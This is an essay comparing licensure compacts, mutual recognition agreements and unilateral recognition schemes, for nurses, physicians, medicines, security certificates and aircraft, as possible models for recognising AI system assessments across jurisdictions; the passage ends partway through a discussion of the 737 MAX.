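# Licensure Compacts and Mutual Recognition as Models for Overseeing AI Across Jurisdictions

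## How permission granted in one jurisdiction comes to count in another

Licensure compacts and mutual recognition agreements are legal arrangements that make one government's decision about a worker or product count in another's territory. A licensure compact lets a nurse, physician or psychologist licensed in one US state work in the other member states. A mutual recognition agreement, usually between countries, lets a manufacturer have a product tested at home and sell it abroad without retesting. Both address the movement of people and goods between jurisdictions (states, countries or unions with their own power to make and enforce rules). Software crosses these boundaries more easily than people or goods do. A company can build and test an artificial intelligence (AI) system in one place and have customers in dozens of jurisdictions the same week, which makes these older arrangements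 a possible pattern for AI oversight.

### Why a license stops at the border

A license is a regulator's permission to carry on an activity that is unlawful without it. A certification is a private body's assurance that someone is skilled, and it gives no legal right to do the work. In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed Americans held a license, including 71.3 percent of healthcare practitioners and technicians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. In the 1950s, only about 5 percent of the workforce needed one, according to the Council of State Governments' guide *Multistate Problem Solving with Interstate Compacts*.

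A US state can make an activity lawful only on its own territory, so its nursing board cannot authorize a nurse to work in a neighboring state. That state has its own entry requirements and its own board to hear complaints. A worker who moves may therefore have to qualify again for a job she already does. In 2018 the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, said this burden falls mostly on military families who move often, lower-income workers trying to enter a trade, and rural patients who might otherwise get care remotely.

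Exporters meet the same obstacle with products. Cernat's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* draws on a survey of more than 8,000 exporters in the European Union (EU). A Greek maker of frozen yogurt needed a halal certificate for some markets, found no accredited certifier in Greece and paid €60,000 a year to use one abroad. A Lithuanian exporter of metal goods said certification cost up to a third of the product's value. More than 90 percent of the certification problems that firms described stemmed at least partly from the procedure, such as where a firm had to go for the test and how long it took, rather than from the foreign standard itself.

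The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) lists the benefits of accepting another regulator's work: less duplicate review, more staff time for emergencies and other priorities, and lighter burdens on small firms. It distinguishes reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but makes its own decision, from recognition, in which it accepts the other's decision with little or no review of its own.

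It is harder to say what a regulator gives up by relying on a foreign decision. APACMed (2026), a medical technology industry body, reports that some governments fear losing national authority, although reliance schemes expressly leave final responsibility with each regulator. The industry body is formally right about responsibility, since the forum's own definition of reliance keeps the relying regulator accountable for its decisions. But the playbook acknowledges that public information about a foreign decision may not be enough, and that audit reports and similar records may stay closed to a second regulator until the two sides negotiate an agreement to share them. Without one, a regulator can be accountable for a decision without having read the evidence behind it, and that accountability is of little use.

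### Compacts, mutual recognition agreements and unilateral recognition

An interstate compact is a contract between US states. Under the nursing compact, for example, a nurse who holds a multistate license from one member state may lawfully take a call from a patient in another member state without getting a second license. The state that issued her license is called the home state, and the patient's state is called a remote state. To form a compact, negotiators agree on a text, and then each state's legislature must pass it as a law, which the governor may veto, as the Law Library of Congress explains. Legislatures are supposed to leave the wording unchanged, because otherwise they are no longer accepting the same offer.

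Compacts bind their members more tightly than the other available instruments. They override conflicting state law, and many set up a joint commission that can fine or expel a member. Courts can also enforce compacts, and the US Supreme Court hears disputes between states. The Council of State Governments' guide says a member can leave only on the compact's own terms, but this does not hold where a compact has no such terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Compacts* (2023) recounts that in 2023 the Supreme Court let New Jersey withdraw from a 1953 compact with New York that did not mention withdrawal. The National Governors Association's *Compacts 101* (2022) counts more than 250 active compacts, on subjects that include river boundaries and disaster relief, and the average state has enacted about 25. Recent growth has been in licensing, and more than 15 further compacts,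 mostly for health professions, were before state legislatures when APHSA's *Understanding Interstate Compacts* (2025) appeared.

A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) is an agreement between governments to accept each other's approvals, inspections or test results. If a Japanese firm wants to sell a wireless router in the EU, for example, a laboratory in Japan tests the router against European rules, and European authorities accept the certificate. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, stress that the usual MRA covers only the competence of named foreign bodies to test against the importing country's requirements, which do not change. They found that only two arrangements for goods, the EU's internal market and the one between Australia and New Zealand, go further and accept the other side's rules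 as good enough.

Governments conclude most mutual recognition agreements (MRAs), some of which are binding and others voluntary. Testing and accreditation bodies also make agreements among themselves, which place no duty on any government. Specialist committees and the authorities that designate the laboratories handle day-to-day operation. Even a binding agreement can go unused. The 1998 MRA between the United States and the EU covered six sectors, but Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two in operation.

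Unilateral recognition is one jurisdiction's decision to accept another's approvals without asking for the same in return. For example, some states let a barber who moves there with a license in good standing work without starting over. North Dakota State University calls these universal licensing recognition laws and notes that they vary widely, with some states requiring residency and others checking whether the original state's requirements were substantially equivalent. Regulators also recognize approvals for products. Australia's medical device regulator accepts evidence of approval from foreign authorities identified in Australian law, though every device must still meet Australian requirements.

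A jurisdiction can accept another's permission unilaterally, without a signed agreement. It writes and enforces the rule and can repeal it, and IMDRF advises regulators to keep that freedom. The drawback is that the regulator that granted the permission may play no active part in the scheme and has made no promise to warn anyone when it changes its decision.

### Trust, discipline and liability

Each of these arrangements has to settle why the second regulator should trust the first, what happens when a worker or product turns out to be dangerous, and who is responsible for any harm. The *Nurse Licensure Compact* (2015), drafted by NCSBN, the national body of state nursing boards, covers all three questions in a few pages.

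Trust comes first because the remote state admits someone it has never examined. The compact therefore sets minimum requirements. For a multistate license, each member must require an approved nursing education, a pass in the national examination, a fingerprint check with the Federal Bureau of Investigation and a record free of felony convictions. Without common requirements, applicants can register where it is easiest and then move. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body whose findings Correia de Brito and colleagues reproduce, listed this "shopping and hopping" among its concerns about the recognition of occupations. A regulator also has to know what the other one assessed. In one of IMDRF's worked examples, a regulator compares its own four risk classes for devices with another's three and discovers that the other exempts low-risk devices from registration. The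 first regulator then leaves those devices out of its scheme, since there is no assessment to accept.

After admitting a practitioner, states can still discipline them through adverse actions, which limit, suspend or end a license or the right to use it in a particular state. Under the nursing compact, only the home state can take adverse action against the license itself, but any member can bar the nurse from working on its own territory. If the home state restricts the license, the nurse loses the right to work in all the other member states until the restriction ends. Boards must promptly report adverse actions, along with serious investigations that are still open, to a shared database. Other states depend on this database to learn of a danger in time to protect their patients.

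The compact subjects a nurse to the licensing board, courts and laws of the state where the patient is when she provides the service. An injured patient can therefore sue in a local court under local law, whichever state issued the license. This rule does not settle whether a home state that licensed her carelessly is liable to patients in another state that relied on its license.

A good solution to one of these problems reduces the need to solve the others. A jurisdiction that can remove a bad product within hours can be less strict about who approved it, while one that would learn of trouble late, or could not make anyone pay for it, has reason to insist on its own tests.

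### From a licensed person to an AI system

An AI model is a trained program, made up of a large set of numbers adjusted on data, that turns an input such as a question or an X-ray into an output. A system is the model plus what surrounds it in use, such as instructions, filters, connected tools and the screen that people see. The developer is the organization that builds the model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use, such as a hospital that buys a program to read scans. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or system can do or how it behaves. An audit is a broader check, preferably by someone outside the organization, of whether a system and the people responsible for it meet stated requirements. It may include examining records and interviewing staff as well as running evaluations.

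The question is whether many jurisdictions can rely on one competent assessment of an AI system or each must assess it again. IMDRF's advice on reliance already covers some AI systems, such as programs that read scans, because its definition of a medical device includes software. Licensure compacts, however, were designed for people, and AI systems differ from licensed people in ways that affect every part of such an agreement.

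One AI system can run as thousands of copies at once, so a test of one copy is evidence about every identical copy, much as type approval for a car design covers each car built to it. In that way an assessment of a model is more valuable than a nurse's examination, which is evidence about her alone. The effect of a mistake is also less contained. If an assessor misses a dangerous habit in a nurse, only her own patients are exposed, but a fault missed in a model is present wherever the model runs, in every jurisdiction that accepted the result. The copies may also be less alike than they look. Two deployers can build on the same model with different instructions and data, and an evaluation of one system may be a poor guide to the other.

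Updates make recognition harder for AI than for professional licenses, because a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the product's name. A nurse remains the same person, identifiable by her fingerprints, and compacts allow for changes in her knowledge. The dental compact in the Arizona Legislature's *SB 1310* (2026), for example, admits only states that make continuing professional development a condition of license renewal. Existing recognition schemes for devices are based on the assumption that the product on sale is the one the first regulator saw, and Brazil's regulator requires a device to be essentially identical to the version approved abroad. Regulators cannot use a version number to decide how much retraining a model can undergo before it stops being "essentially identical." Recognition will save little work if every small change voids the approval,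 but if no change does, regulators will be accepting a product that nobody has tested.

Finally, a company answers for an AI system, and often more than one company does. The nursing compact lets a nurse hold only one multistate license at a time, tied to the state where she primarily lives. An AI system has no home state, so its developer could seek the first approval wherever the assessors are most lenient. This is the same shopping and hopping that worries Australia, but with far more money behind it. When a board suspends a nurse, a ward loses one worker. When a regulator suspends an AI system, every hospital that depends on it may lose the service the same morning, and a regulator who knows that may hesitate. After an injury, the developer can blame the way the deployer set the system up, and the deployer can blame the model. A dispensing error usually leads back to a pharmacist who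 could lose a license, but a faulty model leads back to a firm, often with no licensed individual behind the product. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 6.4 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs held a license in 2025.

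## Choosing what is recognized and in what legal form

A recognition agreement must specify what other jurisdictions will accept, and US states have made different choices for different professions. To compare these choices, suppose that Dana lives in Ohio, has a clean record and wants to treat patients in Colorado and Tennessee, mostly by video. Her profession changes in each example below, but all three states belong to every compact described.

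### One license for every member state

If Dana is a nurse, she needs only the multistate license that Ohio's nursing board issues to residents. She applies to neither Colorado nor Tennessee and pays neither. Home states set their own fees. In Florida, a nurse who already holds a single-state license pays $100 to upgrade it and submits new fingerprints, according to the Florida Board of Nursing's *How do I apply for the Multistate Upgrade?*

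Ohio must check her against 11 requirements. Besides the education, examination and criminal-record rules described earlier, NCSBN's text requires a Social Security number, an English test for some foreign graduates and a case-by-case review of any misdemeanor related to nursing. It also excludes nurses enrolled in an alternative program, which some boards use to monitor nurses instead of disciplining them.

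Ohio can issue the license because Dana legally resides there, as her driver's license, voter registration and tax return show. A nurse can change her legal residence by accident. The Nurse Licensure Compact's website gives the example of an Arizona nurse on a six-month job in Colorado whose driver's license expires. If she replaces it with a Colorado one, she becomes a Colorado resident and has to apply there for a new nursing license. A nurse who lives in a nonmember state such as California can get only single-state licenses, whatever her qualifications.

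This form takes more authority from the remote state than the other forms do. Colorado's board never sees an application from Dana and can act against her only after she has started work. States wanted safeguards in return. Eight states launched the first nursing compact in 2000, but by 2013 adoption had slowed because the text did not require a criminal background check, according to the Nurse Licensure Compact Commission's report for the 2025 fiscal year. Drafters then added uniform entry requirements, and the new version took effect in July 2017, when North Carolina became the 26th state to enact it.

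Forty-three states and territories have enacted the Nurse Licensure Compact, though some cannot use it yet. Massachusetts passed its law in November 2024 and hopes to start in May 2027, according to *The Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC)* by the state's Board of Registration in Nursing. Before then, the board has to rewrite regulations, change its licensing software and get federal approval to run background checks.

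### A privilege tied to a home license

As a physical therapist, Dana would keep her Ohio license and buy a compact privilege, which would legally authorize her to practice in one other named state. According to the PT Compact's *Process & Requirements*, she needs a valid license from the member state where she permanently lives, a driver's license proving she lives there, and no discipline on her record in the past two years.

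Each remote state sets its own fee and may test Dana on its law. In the PT Compact's *Fee and Jurisprudence Table* as of July 2025, every privilege carries a $45 fee for the joint commission, plus a state fee that ranges from nothing in Arizona to $264 in the District of Columbia. Dana would pay $95 for Colorado and $70 for Tennessee. Colorado does not test her on its law, while Tennessee gives her 30 days to finish a course. Twenty of the 34 jurisdictions in the table had some requirement of this kind.

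The price matters to state boards because license fees help fund them. The Counseling Compact's *FAQ for State Boards* advises each state to consider the revenue it may lose when out-of-state licensees switch to privileges and the staff time it may save on collecting documents. A remote state can protect its income by charging more for privileges, which a state in the nursing compact cannot do.

Because the privilege is not a license, some state license-lookup sites do not show it, and some insurers have refused to let therapists bill them after failing to find them there, according to the Physical Therapy Compact Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By the end of 2025, about 98 percent of member states had either listed privilege holders or linked to the compact's own register. The commission issued 12,893 privileges that year to almost 7,000 people.

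Forty jurisdictions belong to the PT Compact, and all but Connecticut, Maine and Rhode Island were issuing and accepting privileges in July 2026, according to the compact's help pages. Much of the delay comes from waiting for the Federal Bureau of Investigation to approve each board's access to criminal records. Pennsylvania and Kansas waited several years for that approval, while Alaska went from enactment to operation in nine months.

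Half of the 14 health-profession compacts in the commission's annual report use the privilege form. One is the dental compact, which would give Dana the same kind of authorization if she were a dentist. It came into force in April 2024, when a seventh state enacted it, according to the Washington State notice *Dentist and Dental Hygienist (DDH) Compact*. Twelve states have now joined, but the compact was not yet operating at the end of 2025. Becker's Dental's *Where 2 interstate dental compacts stand in 2026* (2026) reports that a second dental compact is competing for adoption by the same legislatures. With two compacts, dentistry could end up with two groups of states that do not recognize each other's dentists.

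PSYPACT, the compact for psychologists, moves the decision away from the states. Dana would first obtain a credential called an E.Passport from the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB). According to ASPPB's *E.Passport Quick Guide* (2025), she would need an active license in a member state, based on a doctorate, and no disciplinary action on any license. The PSYPACT commission then authorizes her to treat patients by video in all member states. ASPPB charges $440 for both steps, and yearly renewal costs $140. She needs a separate authorization for short in-person visits.

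PSYPACT covered 43 states and jurisdictions in October 2025. Colorado sets no fee and reviews no applications, but it shares control of the common standard through its seat on the commission. In 2026 the commission relaxed the education rule for psychologists who earned their doctorates before 1985 (Maryland Psychological Association, *Change in Requirements for PSYPACT Participation*, 2026). That decision changed who could practice in every member state.

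### Separate licenses after one check

If Dana is a physician, she will end up with three full licenses, one each from Ohio, Colorado and Tennessee. Members of the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact share only the work of checking applicants, and each state still issues its own license. Dana chooses a state of principal license from the member states where she already holds a full license. She must also either live there, do at least a quarter of her practice there, have her employer there or file federal taxes as a resident of that state. That state's board checks her record and issues a letter of qualification, valid for a year, and the boards she selects then license her based on that letter.

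The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact has stricter entry standards than the nursing compact. A physician needs a specialty certification, must have passed each part of the licensing examination within three attempts, and must have no criminal history or past discipline. About 80 percent of US physicians qualify, according to the compact's commission. The rest can still apply to each state in the ordinary way.

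The compact's text, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact created*, singles out what it calls static qualifications, such as medical education and examination results. Once the principal state has verified these at the source, other boards don't need to verify them again, because they do not change. A disciplinary record can change, so boards have to keep sharing information about it.

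Dana would pay $700 for the letter ($400 to the commission and $300 to Ohio), plus each state's ordinary license fee. In April 2025 these fees ranged from $35 in Pennsylvania to $843 in Texas, according to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *Application Cost*. Colorado charged $382 and Tennessee $510, which brings her total to $1,592. A physical therapist would pay $165 to work in the same two states.

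The letter takes 38 days on average and the licenses another 22, according to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026). North Carolina's ordinary route took about 70 days in May 2026, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *A faster path to NC licensure* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two averages describe different applicants, but the compact appears to save little time on a physician's first new license and much more on those she adds while the letter is valid.

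Each state keeps nearly all its control. It issues and renews its own license, enforces its own continuing-education rules and can require Dana to take a law examination after licensing her. However, if she stops meeting the conditions for having a principal state, she loses every license she obtained through the compact. Of the 46 jurisdictions that have joined, 40 participate fully, two only issue licenses and four are still preparing. The commission points out that states with opposite policies on abortion and gender-affirming care remain members. That would probably be harder if joining meant giving up the power to license.

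### Recognition by one state's statute

Arizona took a different approach in 2019, when it passed a law covering most licensed occupations. If Dana moves to Phoenix, the Arizona board for her profession must license her if she has held an Ohio license in the same field and at the same level for at least a year, is in good standing wherever she has worked, has no disqualifying criminal record, and pays the board's fee. The board can test her on Arizona law, but it does not compare Ohio's training requirements with its own, a step at which many ordinary applications from other states stall.

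More than 20 states have followed with laws of their own, which differ most on whether a board must compare another state's licensing requirements with its own. Pennsylvania's law, also from 2019, allows a license by endorsement only if the other state's requirements are substantially equivalent. To judge equivalence, a board must study every other state's rules, which restores much of the work that Arizona's law removed.

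An Arizona license works only in Arizona, so it would not cover a video call to Colorado, and Dana would have to move to Arizona to get one. The statute suits people who relocate, while the compacts also serve those who live in one state and work in another. But Arizona needed no partners, commission or minimum number of members.

| Legal form | Dana's profession | Cost of adding Colorado and Tennessee | What the remote state decides at entry | Members |
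|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate license | Nurse | Nothing beyond the Ohio license | Nothing | 43 |
| Privilege for each state | Physical therapist | $165 | Its fee and any test of local law | 40, of which 37 active in July 2026 |
| Authorization from a joint commission | Psychologist | $440, covering all members | Nothing on its own | 43 |
| Expedited separate license | Physician | $1,592 | Whether to issue its own license, and the fee | 46, of which 40 take full part |
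| Unilateral recognition (Arizona) | Most licensed occupations | Not available without moving | All the terms, by statute | One state, with similar laws in more than 20 others |

### A product filed once for many states

The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact recognizes products instead of people. Without it, an insurer sends the contract wording for a new life insurance policy to each state's insurance department and waits for each to approve it. In the compact's more than 40 member states, the insurer can file once with a joint commission of state insurance regulators. The compact covers life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care policies, but not car or home insurance.

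The commission first adopts a uniform standard for a type of product, which lists what the contract must and must not contain. Two-thirds of the members have to vote for it. An insurer then submits its form electronically and names the states where it wants to sell. The commission's staff compare the form with the standard. If they approve it, the insurer can sell the policy in each named state where it holds a license to do business. If they refuse, the insurer can appeal to a review panel. Insurers can also file state by state instead of going through the commission.

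A state can opt out of a standard by statute or regulation, and the commission's approval of that type of product then has no effect there. Colorado's Supreme Court held in 2020 that a commission standard could not override a conflicting state statute. Each state still licenses insurers and handles its residents' complaints.

Central approval works for insurance policies because a policy is a fixed text that a reviewer can read in full. The contract an insurer sells in Ohio is word for word the one the commission approved. Copies of an AI model can also be identical, but a reviewer cannot read a model's billions of numbers and learn how it will answer a patient. Approval therefore has to depend on tests of the model's behavior, which cover only a sample of the situations it will meet.

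### Five things an AI arrangement could recognize

Recognizing the *developer* would come closest to licensing Dana. One jurisdiction would examine how a company tests and secures its models and corrects faults, and the others would admit its products based on that finding. The approval would remain valid through every update, which would spare regulators a great deal of work. But because it would not depend on a particular model, it would provide little evidence about any one of them, and a careful company can still release a bad model. Recognition should end if the company changes owners or abandons the procedures that the regulator examined.

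Jurisdictions could instead recognize one *model version*, defined by its exact weights. Regulators could identify it with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file that in practice changes if any part of the file does. Two jurisdictions could then check that they are referring to the same model. Any retraining, however small, would void the approval, and so would compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware. The approval would not cover anything a deployer adds around the model.

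A narrower choice is a *system in a stated use*, such as a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans of adults, with a radiologist reading every scan. The insurance compact is the nearest precedent, since it approves a complete product for a known purpose. Of the five choices, this one gives a hospital in another state the most information, but it is also the easiest to void. A new model, new instructions, use on children or removal of the radiologist would each void it. For a general-purpose chatbot, the stated use would have to be either so broad that no test could cover it or so narrow that it excluded most customers.

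Recognizing the *evaluator*, as European authorities do with Japan's router laboratory, would leave more decisions to each jurisdiction. Two jurisdictions could accept results from a named testing body while requiring different scores. The recognition would lapse if the body lost its accreditation, changed its methods without notice or took a financial stake in a developer it tests. The evaluator would remain recognized after a model update, but somebody would still have to pay it to rerun the tests.

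The deepest form would recognize the other jurisdiction's *rules*, so that a system lawful there would be lawful here. The EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand already do this for goods, but both rest on decades of close economic ties. AI rules are new and change often, so a jurisdiction that accepted another's rules this year could be bound by quite different ones next year. Recognition should therefore end if the other jurisdiction weakens its rules or stops enforcing them, though a lapse in enforcement is harder to see from abroad. Unilateral recognition would also lower the risk, because the accepting jurisdiction could repeal it at once.

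An arrangement can combine several of these. In insurance, each state licenses the company, a joint commission approves the product, and the members share a standard unless they opt out. For AI, a sensible starting point would be to approve systems for stated uses and use the developer's recognized procedures to determine which updates need a new review. The physician compact's idea of static qualifications also helps here. A test result for one exact model version stays true of that version, so no second jurisdiction needs to repeat the test to confirm it. Regulators have to keep checking whether the deployed system still contains that version and whether people still use it as intended.

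### Counting agreements and reviews

The legal form also determines how much governments must negotiate. Twenty jurisdictions would need 190 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, whereas a compact needs one text, which each of the 20 legislatures enacts. A new member would add 20 agreements under the bilateral approach and one enactment under the compact.

Unilateral recognition spreads as slowly as compacts do. Arizona admits license holders from every other state under a single law, so 20 jurisdictions could recognize one another with 20 statutes and no negotiation. But they would lack a compact's shared database and common entry requirements, which persuaded many states to accept nurses they had never examined.

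For AI systems, the number of reviews matters more than the number of agreements because products change so often. Five systems with four updates a year each would produce 20 updates. If each of 20 jurisdictions reviewed every update, they would carry out 400 reviews a year. If one review counted everywhere, they would need only 20. Regulators could then spend 20 times as much staff time on each shared review, which would partly make up for having only one chance to catch a fault.

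Smaller savings are more likely. Suppose every jurisdiction accepts the shared review but adds a local check, as Tennessee does with its course for physical therapists, and each local check takes a tenth of the effort of a full review. The 400 local checks then take as much effort as 40 full reviews, for a total of 60 with the 20 shared reviews. If instead three of the 20 jurisdictions opt out and review every update themselves, they add 60 reviews to the shared 20, for a total of 80. Both totals are far below 400 full reviews, so members could keep a local check or an occasional opt-out without losing most of the benefit.

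The arithmetic leaves out startup time. Massachusetts expects to need 30 months to implement a nursing compact that other states had already been running for years. An AI system updated four times a year would change ten times in that period.

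## Checking whether another jurisdiction's assessors can be trusted

Twenty jurisdictions can replace 400 reviews with 20 only if they trust whoever carries out the 20. Trust is fairly easy in the nursing compact because every board applies the same short list of requirements and the same national examination. Judging a medicine factory, a firewall or an airliner takes more skill, and regulators need a way to check whether their counterparts abroad have it.

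### Inspectors of medicine factories

Drug makers must follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on raw materials, procedures, testing and record-keeping, and inspectors visit factories to check that they do. Before 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the U.S. medicines regulator, and its European counterparts sometimes inspected the same plant in the same year, even when it had a strong record, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). The 1998 mutual recognition agreement had a chapter meant to end this duplication, but the two sides never fully put it into practice, and they rewrote it in 2017.

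Under the US trade representative's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, each side relies on the facts in the other's inspection reports. Neither has to approve the other's drugs or impose the same penalties on a factory.

The FDA judges each European country's authority separately, because national authorities have some freedom in how they apply EU law. Each authority must meet seven criteria: the legal power to inspect, a sound way of handling conflicts of interest, the ability to evaluate and reduce risks, oversight of the factories on its territory, sufficient resources, trained inspectors, and the means to protect the public from bad drugs. It does not have to copy the FDA's procedures.

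To find out whether an authority such as Portugal's meets these criteria, the FDA starts by observing an EU audit of it. The EU already audits its national authorities, using 78 indicators based on those of an international network of more than 50 inspection authorities. The auditors accompany the authority's inspectors into a factory, and the FDA gets three months' notice so that it can send observers.

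Portugal's authority then sends the FDA the audit report and any corrections, a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who carried out those inspections, its written procedures and a list of the factories it oversees. The FDA has 70 days to decide once it has everything in English. It assigned two teams to the work, so it could assess two authorities at a time. The inspection reports are probably the most informative documents, since they show what the inspectors noticed in a real factory, not just what the procedures told them to look for.

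In the other direction, the EU had only one authority to examine, the FDA. It audited the agency, compared US and EU legal requirements, and finished in mid-2017.

Under the annex, the arrangement could not start until the FDA had recognized eight authorities, and it would end if the FDA had not assessed all 28 by July 15, 2019, provided the authorities sent their documents on time. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Recognizes Eight EU Authorities, Triggers Mutual Recognition Provisions* reported that the FDA recognized the first eight, including the United Kingdom's, on November 1, 2017. The FDA recognized the last, Slovakia's, on July 11, 2019, four days before the deadline. Until then, importers throughout the EU had to retest each batch of American medicine on arrival, so even countries that had already passed had an interest in helping the slowest ones.

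Recognition can also be partial. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Malta's recognition for human medicines excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. Slovakia's covers only inspections of plants that make a single chemically synthesized ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. The FDA can therefore accept the work it has confidence in without accepting or rejecting everything an authority does.

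Veterinary medicines went through the same process later. The FDA recognized 16 countries' authorities on May 30, 2023, and the rest on May 29, 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The arrangement still excludes human vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma, drugs still in clinical trials, and gene and cell therapies. The annex required a joint committee to consider including vaccines and plasma products by July 2022, but the FDA postponed this until July 2025. In June 2026, EMA still described their inclusion as a decision for later. Mutual recognition can include vaccines, as the EU's agreement with Australia does, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*.

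After passing its first assessment, each European authority must still undergo an audit every five to six years. The FDA may observe these audits and can conduct its own if six years pass without one. Either side can suspend an authority, giving written reasons. Either side can also reject a single report that looks inconsistent or inadequate, or notify the other side and send its own inspectors.

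This works only if regulators can read each other's inspection reports. The reports often contain trade secrets, which the FDA could not share without each company's consent until Congress changed the law in 2012. Before sharing them, the FDA must certify that the foreign government can protect the information and get its written promise to do so. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States.

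### Security certificates with a ceiling

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Governments that join the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates.

Common Criteria India's *International Partners* distinguishes certificate-authorizing members, which issue certificates and accept those of others, from certificate-consuming members, which only accept them. Cyprus joined as a consuming member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A consuming member needs no laboratory or examination of its competence because nobody relies on its work, but it also has less expertise to notice when a certificate it accepts is bad.

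Authorizing members check one another by peer review. Before a country can issue certificates, experts from existing members watch its certification body take real products through certification, and members repeat such checks periodically. This resembles the FDA's observation of European audits, except that the observers are fellow certifiers.

The members also limit the level of evaluation they accept from one another. The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. Level 1 involves basic testing of what the product does, and level 7 requires mathematical proof about its design. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognize certificates only up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile. This profile lists security requirements and test activities for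 one type of product. An international technical group writes it, and the arrangement's management committee endorses it. If Germany certifies a firewall at level 4 without such a profile, Japan only has to recognize the certificate as level 2.

These limits date from 2014, when the current arrangement replaced one from 2000, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's information security agency. The older arrangement accepted certificates up to level 4 without requiring a shared profile. A plausible reason for the change is that competent laboratories run basic tests in much the same way, but deeper analysis depends on how well the evaluator understands the design and guesses where an attacker would try to get in. A shared profile removes some of that discretion by specifying what every laboratory should test.

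Members can also lose their basis for recognizing an assessor when another member changes who issues its certificates. An EU certification scheme for the same kinds of products took effect in early 2025. According to FMV, the Swedish defense procurement agency, the scheme barred the EU's national certification bodies from issuing new certificates under their own schemes after February 27, 2026, and passed the work to private bodies. The recognition arrangement had assumed that governments would issue certificates or supervise those who did, so its management committee had to write procedures to let the private European bodies use its mark. Other members' reviews of the old certifiers gave them little information about the companies replacing them.

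### Accreditors who check one another

Because governments cannot send observers to every laboratory in the world, for ordinary products they often rely on accreditation, a formal finding that a testing or certifying body is competent. Suppose a laboratory in Mexico tests electrical cable for export. A Mexican accreditation body examines its staff, equipment and methods. Experts from other countries' accreditation bodies then evaluate the Mexican body against ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors. They do so through the Inter-American Accreditation Cooperation (IAAC), a regional group that must itself pass an evaluation by independent peers, according to IAAC's *International recognition*.

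For a quarter century, two organizations ran the worldwide version of this system. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered bodies that certify products, people and management systems. Their members voted in 2019 to merge. The merged organization, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, began operating on January 1, 2026, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, from the US accreditation body ANAB. Existing accreditations and marks remain valid during the transition, and IAF (2026) said the six regional groups would support peer evaluations as before.

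UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere." A regulator in Kenya can accept the Mexican laboratory's report without knowing anything about Mexico. But each layer examines only the competence of the layer below, and nobody above the laboratory examines the cable itself. The evaluators also belong to a small community, and someone who writes a harsh report this year may later be evaluated by the colleagues they criticized. However, a weak member lowers the value of everyone's mark, so the others have a reason to be strict.

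Accreditation also shows only that a laboratory performs a test correctly. If the test misses the real danger, every accredited laboratory will miss it too, and their matching results will look like confirmation. This is a much larger worry for tests of AI systems than for tests of cable, which engineers have been testing for more than a century.

### What European regulators accepted about the 737 MAX

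Aviation authorities inspect one another's work selectively. When Boeing designs an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must validate that certification before European airlines can fly the plane. A US-EU safety agreement has governed this process since 2011. Under FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, each authority treats the other's certification as equally valid to a finding made under its own rules. The FAA lets approved people outside government, including manufacturers' staff, make some findings on its behalf, and Europe accepts those too.

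Boeing applied in 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, a new version of a plane first certified in 1967. EASA examined it but concentrated on new features that others had pointed out, new compliance questions, and differences between American and European rules. It looked closely at the engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. The FAA and EASA both approved the plane in March 2017.

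Neither had properly examined the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) notes that Boeing had rated an unintended activation as a "major" failure instead of a hazardous or catastrophic one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. Nobody had adequately flagged to EASA that MCAS was new or critical.

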